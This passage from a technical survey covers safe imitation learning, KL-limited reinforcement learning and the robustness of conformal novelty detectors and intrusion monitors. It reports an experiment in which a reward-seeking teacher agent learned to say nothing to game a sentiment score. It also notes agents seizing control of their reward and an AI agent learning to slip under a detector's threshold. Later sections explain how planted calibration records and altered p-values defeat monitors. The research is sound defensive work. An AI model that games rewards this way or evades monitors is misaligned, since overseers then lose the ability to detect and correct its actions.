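A shorter list of models may not contain the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a computational model will always differ somewhat from a real person. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* that robots often can't copy people in every situation because robots perceive and move differently.

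If every model is wrong in the same way, the imitator makes mistakes without asking. Suppose the clerk never gives full refunds in the evening, but none of the models accounts for the time of day, and all of them assign full refunds a probability of 3%. The imitator will then give full refunds in the evening too, and it won't ask first because the models agree.

A conformal test needs no model of the demonstrator, but it assumes exchangeability, which can fail as soon as the agent's actions lead to new situations. The pessimistic imitator's assumption concerns only how the demonstrator behaves, and it holds in whatever situations the agent reaches. The imitator also limits how often the agent does things the demonstrator wouldn't, while the conformal test limits only false alarms.

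### Maximising reward while staying close to an imitator

Many AI systems learn to maximise a reward as well as to imitate people. If the reward differs even slightly from what the designers want, maximising it can have very bad results. A common precaution is to keep the agent close to a trusted base policy β by limiting the KL divergence of the agent's policy π from it:

KL(π‖β) = sum over actions of π(action) × log₂[π(action)/β(action)]

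This is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the agent chooses the actions. For a whole task, the ratio compares the probabilities of the full sequence of actions. In language models, the base policy is typically a model trained to predict text, much of it written by people.

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this limit, like a cap on the likelihood ratio, can hold relative to an imitation model without holding relative to the people it imitates. Suppose a clerk never approves a certain refund, an imitation model approves it 1% of the time, and the agent copies the model exactly. The agent's divergence from the model is zero, and the clerk's divergence from the model is only 0.015 bits. But the agent's divergence from the clerk is infinite, because the agent sometimes approves a refund that the clerk never approves.

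An agent seeking reward can also increase such a small probability. In the earlier two-model example, the ordinary Bayesian imitator gives full refunds a probability of 2.5%. If the reward is customer satisfaction, the agent can always give a full refund, and its KL divergence from the imitator is then log₂(1/0.025), or 5.3 bits.

### Theorem 1 and the clerk who changes after a new event

The paper's main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable policy and gives more prior weight to shorter programs. Let E be an event that has never happened before and happens now, U the measure of reward, and v any amount of reward below the maximum the agent could expect. Then some policy earns more than v in expectation, and its divergence from the imitator, from then on, is less than

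d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) bits

Here K is the length of the shortest program that computes its argument, ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a constant that Cohen and colleagues describe as small. The bound does not depend on the demonstrators' behaviour or the number of steps remaining.

Suppose the refund agent has never had a request in a certain foreign currency. One hypothesis is that the clerk follows the usual rules until the first such request and gives everyone a full refund from then on. This hypothesis matches the usual rules in every case so far, so past records can't count against it. If it has a weight of one in a million when the first such request arrives, the agent can give full refunds forever while adding at most about 20 bits to its total divergence from the imitator. The first few full refunds raise the imitator's weight on this hypothesis,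 so later ones add very little.

For every program that models the demonstrator, the proof constructs a new program that follows the original until E happens and pursues reward afterwards. If the added instructions take 100 bits, the new program has at least 2^(−100) times the original's prior weight. The two programs make the same predictions until E, so the data before E don't change this ratio. Switching to pursuing reward therefore uses at most 100 bits of the agent's allowance, which is only 0.0001 bits per step over a million steps. The agent can also save its whole allowance for E by imitating people until then.

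The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists close to the imitator, but not that this policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues argue separately that near-maximal reward often requires bad behaviour, such as taking control of the reward itself. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that an advanced system trained only to imitate humans would threaten humanity with extinction. The theorem, by contrast, concerns agents that also pursue a reward.

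### Why more demonstrations help so slowly

More demonstrations make the imitator more accurate in familiar situations, but in the theorem they help only because simple events that occur in them are no longer new. The agent then has to wait for a new event E that takes a longer program to describe, so K(E) is higher.

Simple new events don't run out quickly. One such event is the clock reaching a particular step. After a billion steps of demonstrations, the agent could wait for step 10¹². After a trillion, it could wait for step 10¹⁵, which takes hardly any more code to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. As a practical example, they cite self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

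Limiting total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event, would be worse than limiting KL divergence. If the limit were 1%, the agent could move 1% of its probability to whichever actions earned the most reward, even if the base policy never took them. Cohen and colleagues prove that only reward-maximising actions become more likely under such a limit, even if the base policy is the trusted person. A finite KL divergence at least prevents the agent from taking actions that have zero probability under the base policy.

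### A teacher who learned to say nothing

To look for this effect in a real system, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation of 256 tokens. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model, wrote the student's lines and was also the base policy. The agent's reward was a sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive each student reply was. Over the whole conversation, the agent's divergence from Mixtral could be at most 10 or 20 nats, which is about 14 or 29 bits.

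With the 20-nat limit, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. It used most of the 20 nats on the first few silences, after which Mixtral assigned further silence a high probability. With a 10-nat limit, the agent followed the same strategy less consistently. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the base model's teacher better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% with the 10-nat agent.

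With an allowance of 10 nats, an agent can always follow a pattern of behaviour that has a probability of 1 in 22,026 under the base model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep responding with silence to a student who had said, "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, Mixtral overestimated how often people do this, though nobody measured the true rate. When they retrained the agents on conversations twice as long with the same total allowance, the agents were silent about as often as before with 10 nats and more often with 20. A limit that looks strict per token may therefore still allow a permanent change of behaviour.

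The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitation model into simple behaviour that people wouldn't show. It doesn't test the theorem directly, because Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator. It also doesn't show that the highest-reward behaviour is usually simple.

### Staying close to the pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose using the pessimistic imitator as the base policy. As long as its plausible models include the true policy, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. Replacing the demonstrator with the imitator in the KL formula therefore never lowers the divergence, so an agent that stays within 10 bits of the imitator also stays within 10 bits of the demonstrator. In the refund example, if model B is correct, a full refund has probability zero, so the agent can't give one under any finite allowance.

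But if the plausible models share no action, no policy is within any finite divergence of the imitator, and the agent has to stop or ask. The agent also can't use strategies that no demonstrator would consider, however good they are. Cohen and colleagues describe the aim as decent superhuman performance without catastrophe rather than the best possible performance.

The larger obstacle is computation, because updating the weights of all computable policies is infeasible. Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. They suggest that an ensemble, a group of separately trained models, might be a step toward one. But they hesitate to recommend an ensemble where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. For example, five networks trained on the same demonstrations could all miss the same rule about evening refunds.

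### Ensembles and consensus sampling

Studies of ensemble disagreement give mixed results. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) reports that larger disagreement generally went with larger prediction errors in regions the expert's data covered. However, the agent most needs a warning outside those regions. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) reports that, for one type of learner, disagreement often stayed below its threshold and so gave almost no signal. *CubeDAgger* (2025) explains that a suitable threshold is hard to choose in advance, and instead controls the amount of disagreement during training.

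Taking the lowest probability is practical for a small, fixed group of models. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give an algorithm that only needs to draw outputs from each model and compute their probabilities. In its strictest form, it draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability equal to the lowest probability any model gives it, divided by the average across the models. Otherwise it abstains. With the two refund models, it would accept 83% of proposed referrals, 67% of partial refunds and no full refunds. It therefore produces each output with the same probability as the pessimistic imitator, but abstains instead of asking the demonstrator.

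For any set of unsafe outputs, this form of the algorithm is no more likely to produce one than the safest model in the group. Nobody needs to know which model that is, and no model has to match a human demonstrator exactly. But if every model gives the same unsafe output a high probability, the algorithm may produce it.

The algorithm abstains often when outputs are long. Suppose two models write 100 words each. At every word, each model has a 10% chance of choosing a word the other would never use, and they otherwise agree. The chance that a model writes all 100 words without such a choice is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, so the algorithm would abstain almost every time. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little. They expect more overlap on yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers such as chemical formulas.

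### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use no Bayesian weights and instead assume that what a mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. They object that Bayesian methods need a prior that at least approximately includes the truth, and an environment simple enough for the calculations.

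They prove that under this assumption alone, an agent must in the worst case either keep asking at a constant rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. An agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The pessimistic imitator's list must also contain the mentor's policy, but unlike that list, this class may be uncountable.

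*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to agents that also seek reward in environments where some mistakes are permanent. The agent predicts what the mentor would do, then finds the nearest earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If that situation is more than ε away, the agent asks again. This resembles Devroye and Wise's rule, with a ball of radius ε around each situation in which the mentor answered. The longer the agent is meant to be used, the smaller ε is.

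As the number of steps T grows, the agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks tends to zero. The bound on that share is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions describing a situation. If we ignore constants, the bound falls to 10% after a million steps for n = 2, but only after 10⁴² steps for n = 20. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded demonstrations could improve this considerably.

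The method also needs exact distances that reflect which situations carry similar risks. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks, but if the danger rose sharply above 3 mm, a distance based on size alone would be misleading. They compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem.

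## Network intrusion detection: opponents who adapt to the detector

Network attackers have a reason to make their traffic look ordinary, so a monitor faces novel examples chosen to get past it. In *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, Li (2026) tested how well a conformal guarantee holds when someone alters the traffic after calibration.

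Li fine-tuned language models to classify network flows. A flow is a summary of one exchange between computers, with measurements such as duration and number of packets. The model gives each of five labels a probability, and a label's score is one minus its probability. The system returns every label that scores no higher than a threshold set on 300 calibration flows. If it returns exactly one label, it acts on that label; otherwise, a human analyst decides. At α = 5%, the returned set contains the true label of a new exchangeable flow with probability at least 95%. Leaving out the true label corresponds to a false alarm in a novelty test.

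### Recalibrating on altered traffic

Li took three public network traffic datasets and randomly changed, within fixed limits, the measurements that an attacker can influence. The table shows how often the returned set contained the true label with the LLaMA3-8B model at the smaller of two limits.

| Collection | Old threshold | Reweighted calibration data | Calibrated on altered flows | True label ranked first |
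|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 85% | 90% | 95% | 92% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 39% | 39% | 95% | 32% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 9% | 51% | 97% | 15% |

The old threshold failed because the altered flows were no longer exchangeable with the calibration flows. Reweighting by likelihood ratios, the remedy for a changed mix of situations, helped only partly. With the larger limit, coverage on RT-IoT2022 after reweighting was 16%, 73% and 64% in three repetitions. Li suggests that a few calibration flows had nearly all the weight.

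Altering the calibration flows by the same random process restores exchangeability and therefore the guarantee, but it can't recover the information that the model has lost. On CIC-IDS-2018, the system returned an average of 4.2 of the five labels, so an analyst learns very little from its output. The 95% coverage is also an average over kinds of traffic. For one rare kind of attack in HIKARI-2021, coverage was only 48%. Using a separate threshold for each label raised the lowest coverage to 98%.

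This recalibration requires knowing how the opponent alters traffic. Li also tested an opponent who could consult the detector's scores. On CIC-IDS-2018, coverage with the recalibrated threshold fell to about 87% for LLaMA3-8B and to between 76% and 79% for Qwen3-8B. If the total variation distance between the calibration scores and the scores in use is at most δ, coverage is at least 95% − δ. Coverage of 76% therefore means the distance was at least 19 percentage points, but it doesn't limit how large the distance could be with another opponent.

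### An opponent who knows the threshold

A novelty test calibrated on normal traffic flags at most 5% of normal traffic on average, even when an opponent knows the score, the calibration set and the threshold. The rank argument behind this limit concerns only normal items, which this opponent doesn't alter.

The opponent chooses the novel items, so if even one harmful item scores below a fixed threshold, the opponent can send it every time, for a miss rate of 100%. Otherwise, the miss rate is zero. Calibrating on normal items isn't enough to determine which case applies. In the dishwasher example, any harmful movement within 3.1 cm of a training demonstration passes. An AI agent rewarded for avoiding alarms could learn to exploit this without anyone intending it.

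### How far the threshold must move

If the opponent can change an item by at most a distance ε, and the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, then the opponent can change the score by at most Lε. Let t be the ordinary conformal threshold.

- To accept altered normal items, the engineer raises the threshold to t + Lε. A normal item that scored at most t before the change scores at most t + Lε after it, so the false alarm rate stays at or below α.
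- To catch disguised novel items, the engineer lowers the threshold to t − Lε. A novel item that scored above t before the disguise still scores above t − Lε.

The two adjustments move the threshold in opposite directions, so a single threshold can't include both. With the threshold at t + Lε, the test is certain to catch a disguised item only if its original score was above t + 2Lε.

The distance to the nearest training demonstration has L = 1, because moving an action by 0.5 cm changes its distance to any demonstration by at most 0.5 cm. In the dishwasher example, the threshold of 3.1 cm would rise to 3.6 cm or fall to 2.6 cm. With the higher threshold, the test reliably catches only movements that were originally more than 4.1 cm from every training demonstration.

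The loss in detector performance depends on how many scores lie near the threshold. Suppose normal scores follow a standard normal distribution, novel scores average three standard deviations higher, and an opponent can move any score by 0.5.

| Threshold | Normal items flagged | Altered normal items flagged, at worst | Novel items caught | Disguised novel items caught, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
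| t = 1.645 | 5% | 13% | 91% | 80% |
| t + 0.5 | 1.6% | 5% | 80% | 64% |
| t − 0.5 | 13% | 26% | 97% | 91% |

The rise from 5% to 13% in the first row equals the probability that a normal score lies at most 0.5 below the threshold. Li proves the corresponding identity for coverage, and that identity also holds for changes that affect some items more than others.

Small changes to many measurements add up. An opponent who can change each of 100 measurements by 0.1 can move an item by a distance of 1, so the threshold must move ten times as far as it would for a single measurement. The rate L is also hard to bound for a neural network. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) reviews methods that average the score over random noise or use networks whose output can change only at a limited rate.

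Qian and Xing study calibration on altered examples when the strength of the opponent's changes is unknown. They show that for small changes, stronger alterations during calibration shift the range of opponents for which coverage stays near its target, but do not widen it. The example above behaves the same way. The threshold t keeps the false alarm rate between 2% and 8% for upward shifts in score of up to 0.24. The threshold t + 0.5 keeps it in that range for shifts between 0.09 and 0.74, but flags fewer than 2% of unaltered items.

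### Measurements the opponent cannot change

If the score uses only measurements that the opponent can't affect, the opponent can't change the score, and the threshold can stay the same. Coverage is then the same with and without an attack, even if the opponent knows the threshold and the true label. Li tested this on RT-IoT2022 with three language models, again with an opponent who could consult the models' scores.

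Using all measurements, the models chose the correct label for more than 99% of unaltered flows, but coverage under attack was below 1%. Li then removed the measurements the attacker controlled, along with any that depended on them, such as a rate calculated from a packet count. None of 180 attempted attacks changed the remaining input. Accuracy on unaltered traffic fell by 7 to 14 percentage points, to between 86% and 92%. When Li removed only the directly controlled measurements, the attack still reduced coverage by 0.5 to 1 point.

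Li found the dependent measurements by trying random changes and seeing what else changed, so the procedure could miss a dependency that those changes didn't reveal. A new kind of attack that looks ordinary in the remaining measurements would still go undetected.

### Planted demonstrations

An opponent who can add records to the calibration set can move the threshold. Suppose a calibration set of 999 records contains 50 planted ones, all with extremely high scores. At α = 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest score, which is also the 50th highest, so it is the lowest of the planted scores. The opponent can therefore set the threshold above the score of any harmful action.

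Fewer planted records do less damage. With k planted records at the top, the threshold is the (50 − k)th highest genuine score, and the average false alarm rate is (50 − k)/(1,000 − k). The table shows the effect on power, using the same normal distributions as before.

| Planted records among 999 | False alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 91% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 90% |
| 25 | 2.6% | 85% |
| 40 | 1.0% | 75% |
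| 49 | 0.1% | 47% |
| 50 | as low as 0% | as low as 0% |

With α fixed at 0.05, an opponent must plant about 5% of the records to control the threshold, however large the archive grows. If α shrinks as 1/(n + 1), the threshold is always the highest score, so the opponent can control it by planting a single record.

An opponent who wants the operators to switch the monitor off could instead plant very ordinary records, which lower the threshold. This is much less efficient, since doubling the false alarm rate to 10% would take 500 planted records out of 999.

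An opponent could also tamper with the training set. If the score is the distance to the nearest training demonstration, one planted demonstration of a harmful action gives that action a score of zero. Using the distance to the fifth-nearest demonstration would force the opponent to plant five.

If the engineer knows that at most ten calibration records are planted, they can set the threshold at the 60th highest score instead of the 50th. The threshold then lies between the 50th and 60th highest genuine scores, so the average false alarm rate is between 5.1% and 6.1%.

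### Reference data with unnoticed outliers

Reference data can also contain novel items by accident. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove that with n₀ normal and n₁ novel records in the calibration set, the false alarm rate is at most

α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F₁)

where F₁ is the expected share of those novel records that score no higher than the threshold. If novel records usually score high, F₁ is small and the test raises fewer false alarms than its target allows, at the cost of power. With ten high-scoring novel records among 999, the bound is 4.0%, as in the table. If novel records tend to score lower than normal ones, false alarms can exceed the target.

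Deleting the records with the highest scores removes unusual normal records as well as novel ones. Bashari and colleagues instead ask people to label the 50 records with the highest scores, then delete only those confirmed as novel. They compared the options on six image datasets with 3% contamination and a 1% target.

| Treatment of the calibration set | False alarm rate | Power relative to no cleaning |
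|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 1 |
| Delete the top 3% of scores | 2.7% | 2.8 |
| Label the top 50 and delete confirmed novelties | 1.0% | 1.5 |
| Remove every novel record (not possible in practice) | 1.0% | 1.5 |
| Label 50 random records and keep only the normal ones | 0% | 0 |

The last option fails because 50 records can't produce a p-value as low as 1%. Labelling the highest-scoring records should also work against planted extreme records, since reviewers see those first, but only if the reviewers can recognise them. The proof assumes that the novel records are independent draws from one distribution, so it doesn't cover an opponent who designs records to fool the reviewers.

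### A few altered p-values in a batch

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged items (the false discovery rate), is itself vulnerable to tampering. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg*, Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025) consider an opponent who sees all the p-values in a batch and can then change a few of them. They simulated batches of 1,000 items, 100 of them novel, with a target false discovery rate of 10%. Without interference, the actual rate was 9%.

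| Ordinary p-values changed | False discovery rate, novel scores 1 standard deviation higher | False discovery rate, novel scores 2 standard deviations higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 14% |
| 10 | 84% | 36% |
| 100 | 91% | 72% |

When novel items barely stand out, the procedure usually flags nothing, which counts as a false discovery rate of zero. If one ordinary item then gets a p-value near zero, it may be the only item flagged, which makes the share of false alarms 100%. When the procedure already flags 100 items correctly, one more false alarm barely raises that share.

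Chen and colleagues also tested conformal p-values on batches of 1,000 credit card transactions, 100 of them fraudulent. Changing five p-values raised the false discovery rate from 8% to 17%, and changing 20 raised it from 9% to 31%. An auditor has the most reason to suspect manipulation when the detector is weak and the list of flagged items is short.

### Limiting both kinds of error on arbitrary test items

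Under stronger assumptions, a detector can limit misses as well as false alarms, whatever the opponent sends. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies a classifier that may decline to classify some items. It learns from n labelled examples drawn from a distribution P. An opponent who knows the training data, the classifier and the algorithm then replaces any number of n ordinary test items with items of their choice. The algorithm, Rejectron, receives the whole test batch without labels and decides which items to reject.

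Rejectron requires a class of classifiers that contains the true labelling rule. It works as follows:

1. Choose a classifier h from the class that makes no mistakes on the training examples.
2. Look for another classifier in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test batch, counting only items not yet rejected.
3. If there is one, reject every item on which the two disagree, and repeat step 2.
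4. If there is none, stop and use h on the remaining items.

Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, the accepted items that h misclassifies make up at most a fraction ε of the batch. Otherwise the true rule, which agrees with h on the training examples, would be a classifier of the kind sought in step 2, and the algorithm would have continued.

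Rejectron also never rejects a training example. If it rejected a large share of fresh items from P, some training examples would almost certainly have been among the rejected items too, provided the class is not too rich. Goldwasser and colleagues measure richness by the VC dimension d, the largest number of items that the class can label in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the batch that is accepted but misclassified and the share of the original ordinary items that would be rejected are both at most

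√((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

The rate can't be improved in general beyond logarithmic factors.

Human demonstrations fit this framework if we label them all "acceptable". Suppose people use grips of 8 to 12 newtons, and the acceptable forces are known to form an interval. The first classifier might accept everything from 0 to 20 newtons, but one that accepts only 8 to 12 newtons would also fit every demonstration. If 30 of 1,000 proposed grips are at 15 newtons and ε is 2%, the two classifiers disagree on 3% of the batch. This is more than ε, so Rejectron rejects every grip outside the range of 8 to 12 newtons. If only ten proposals were at 15 newtons, it could accept all ten. The guarantee limits the share of mistakes in the batch, so it can't rule out a single dangerous action.

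The bound on misses is consistent with the earlier proof that no test can decide whether one action lies in the support, because that proof allowed any distribution, while Rejectron assumes that the true boundary belongs to a known, limited class. For an arm with seven joints and one range of acceptable positions per joint, the class has VC dimension 14. Both error rates are then at most about 20% with 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 test actions, 7% with 100,000 of each, and 2.4% with a million of each.

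The guarantee weakens if no classifier in the class is exactly right. When the best one is wrong on a fraction η of examples, no algorithm can guarantee that both rates stay below √(η/8), which is 3.5% for η = 1%. The guarantee also requires the correct label to depend only on the recorded features. Li excluded flows with identical descriptions but different labels, but a real monitor would have to handle them.

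The algorithm needs the batch because an opponent can find a single mistake and repeat it, and each copy looks ordinary unless it is seen with the others. In an experiment with handwritten letters, SelectiveNet, which decides what to reject without seeing the test batch, misclassified every copy of the repeated letters. A simplified version of the batch method, which trained a model to tell training items from test items, kept both error and rejection rates low. An intrusion detector could use this method to review each day's traffic, but not to block an attack as it arrived.

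An opponent may also add training examples, as long as their labels are correct and the original n examples remain. Correctly labelled examples only narrow the set of classifiers that fit the data. The bound doesn't limit how many test items Rejectron rejects in total, so Rejectron may reject the whole batch if the opponent replaces all of it.

### Faster algorithms and streams of items

Searching the class for a disagreeing classifier can be computationally hard. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) prove that the task is equivalent to a simpler learning problem with one-sided noise. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the first complete algorithms that remain efficient in high dimensions, for classes such as half-spaces, which divide items with a flat boundary.

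Testable learning under distribution shift is less demanding than rejecting individual test items, since the learner may reject the whole test batch. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent proof that the two problems are equivalent when the learner can assume nothing about the distribution, though researchers had hoped that testable learning would be easier to compute.

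*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) replaces the batch with a stream in which an opponent can insert any number of items among the ordinary ones. For each item, the learner predicts a label or abstains, then sees the true label. There is no penalty for abstaining on an inserted item. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary items, Blanchard and colleagues' method makes at most d · ln(1 + T)/ln(4/3) mistakes in T steps and abstains on an average of at most two ordinary items. For the seven-joint arm, that is at most 672 mistakes in a million steps.

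That distribution is unknown when a monitor has only a set of demonstrations. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first method for this case that works for every class of finite VC dimension. Its mistakes and false abstentions both grow roughly as T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues reduce this to √(dT), which is about 3,700 of each for the arm, ignoring constants, and prove that no method can do better in general. Their result requires the opponent to choose all the inserted items in advance. Against opponents who react to the learner, both papers have guarantees only for classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers.

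### A policy that stops in unfamiliar conditions

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to policies that act over many steps. The learner has an expert's full demonstrations from a training environment. It also has recordings of the same expert in a new environment, but these show only the situations, not the actions. The new environment may respond to actions completely differently. The method, SeqRejectron, chooses a base policy and a small group of other policies that also fit the demonstrations, and stops as soon as one of them disagrees with the base policy.

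When all the candidate policies are deterministic and the expert is one of them, the method rarely stops in the training environment and has little extra cost before it stops in the new one. The number of recordings it needs doesn't grow with the length of the task if the total cost of a run is bounded and the same rule applies at every step. But the bound is loose, and for 2¹⁰⁰ candidate policies it requires more than ten million recordings from each environment to limit both the stopping rate and the extra cost to 10% with 95% confidence.

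Goel and colleagues tested an approximate version that hands control to the expert instead of stopping, with 30 demonstrations in five simulated environments. When a pendulum was made 40% heavier, the method closed 99.8% of the performance gap between the base policy and the expert. In the pendulum's training environment, it handed over control in 2.4% of runs. For a walking robot with weakened motors, it closed 51% of the gap. Simpler rules based on disagreement within a group of policies did about as well, except on the pendulum. The method gave no benefit after a single shove to the walking robot, because the situations that followed looked familiar.

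The method needs recordings of the expert in the new environment, which may not exist before the policy is deployed. It also doesn't limit how often the policy stops in that environment, so a large change could make the policy stop in nearly every run.
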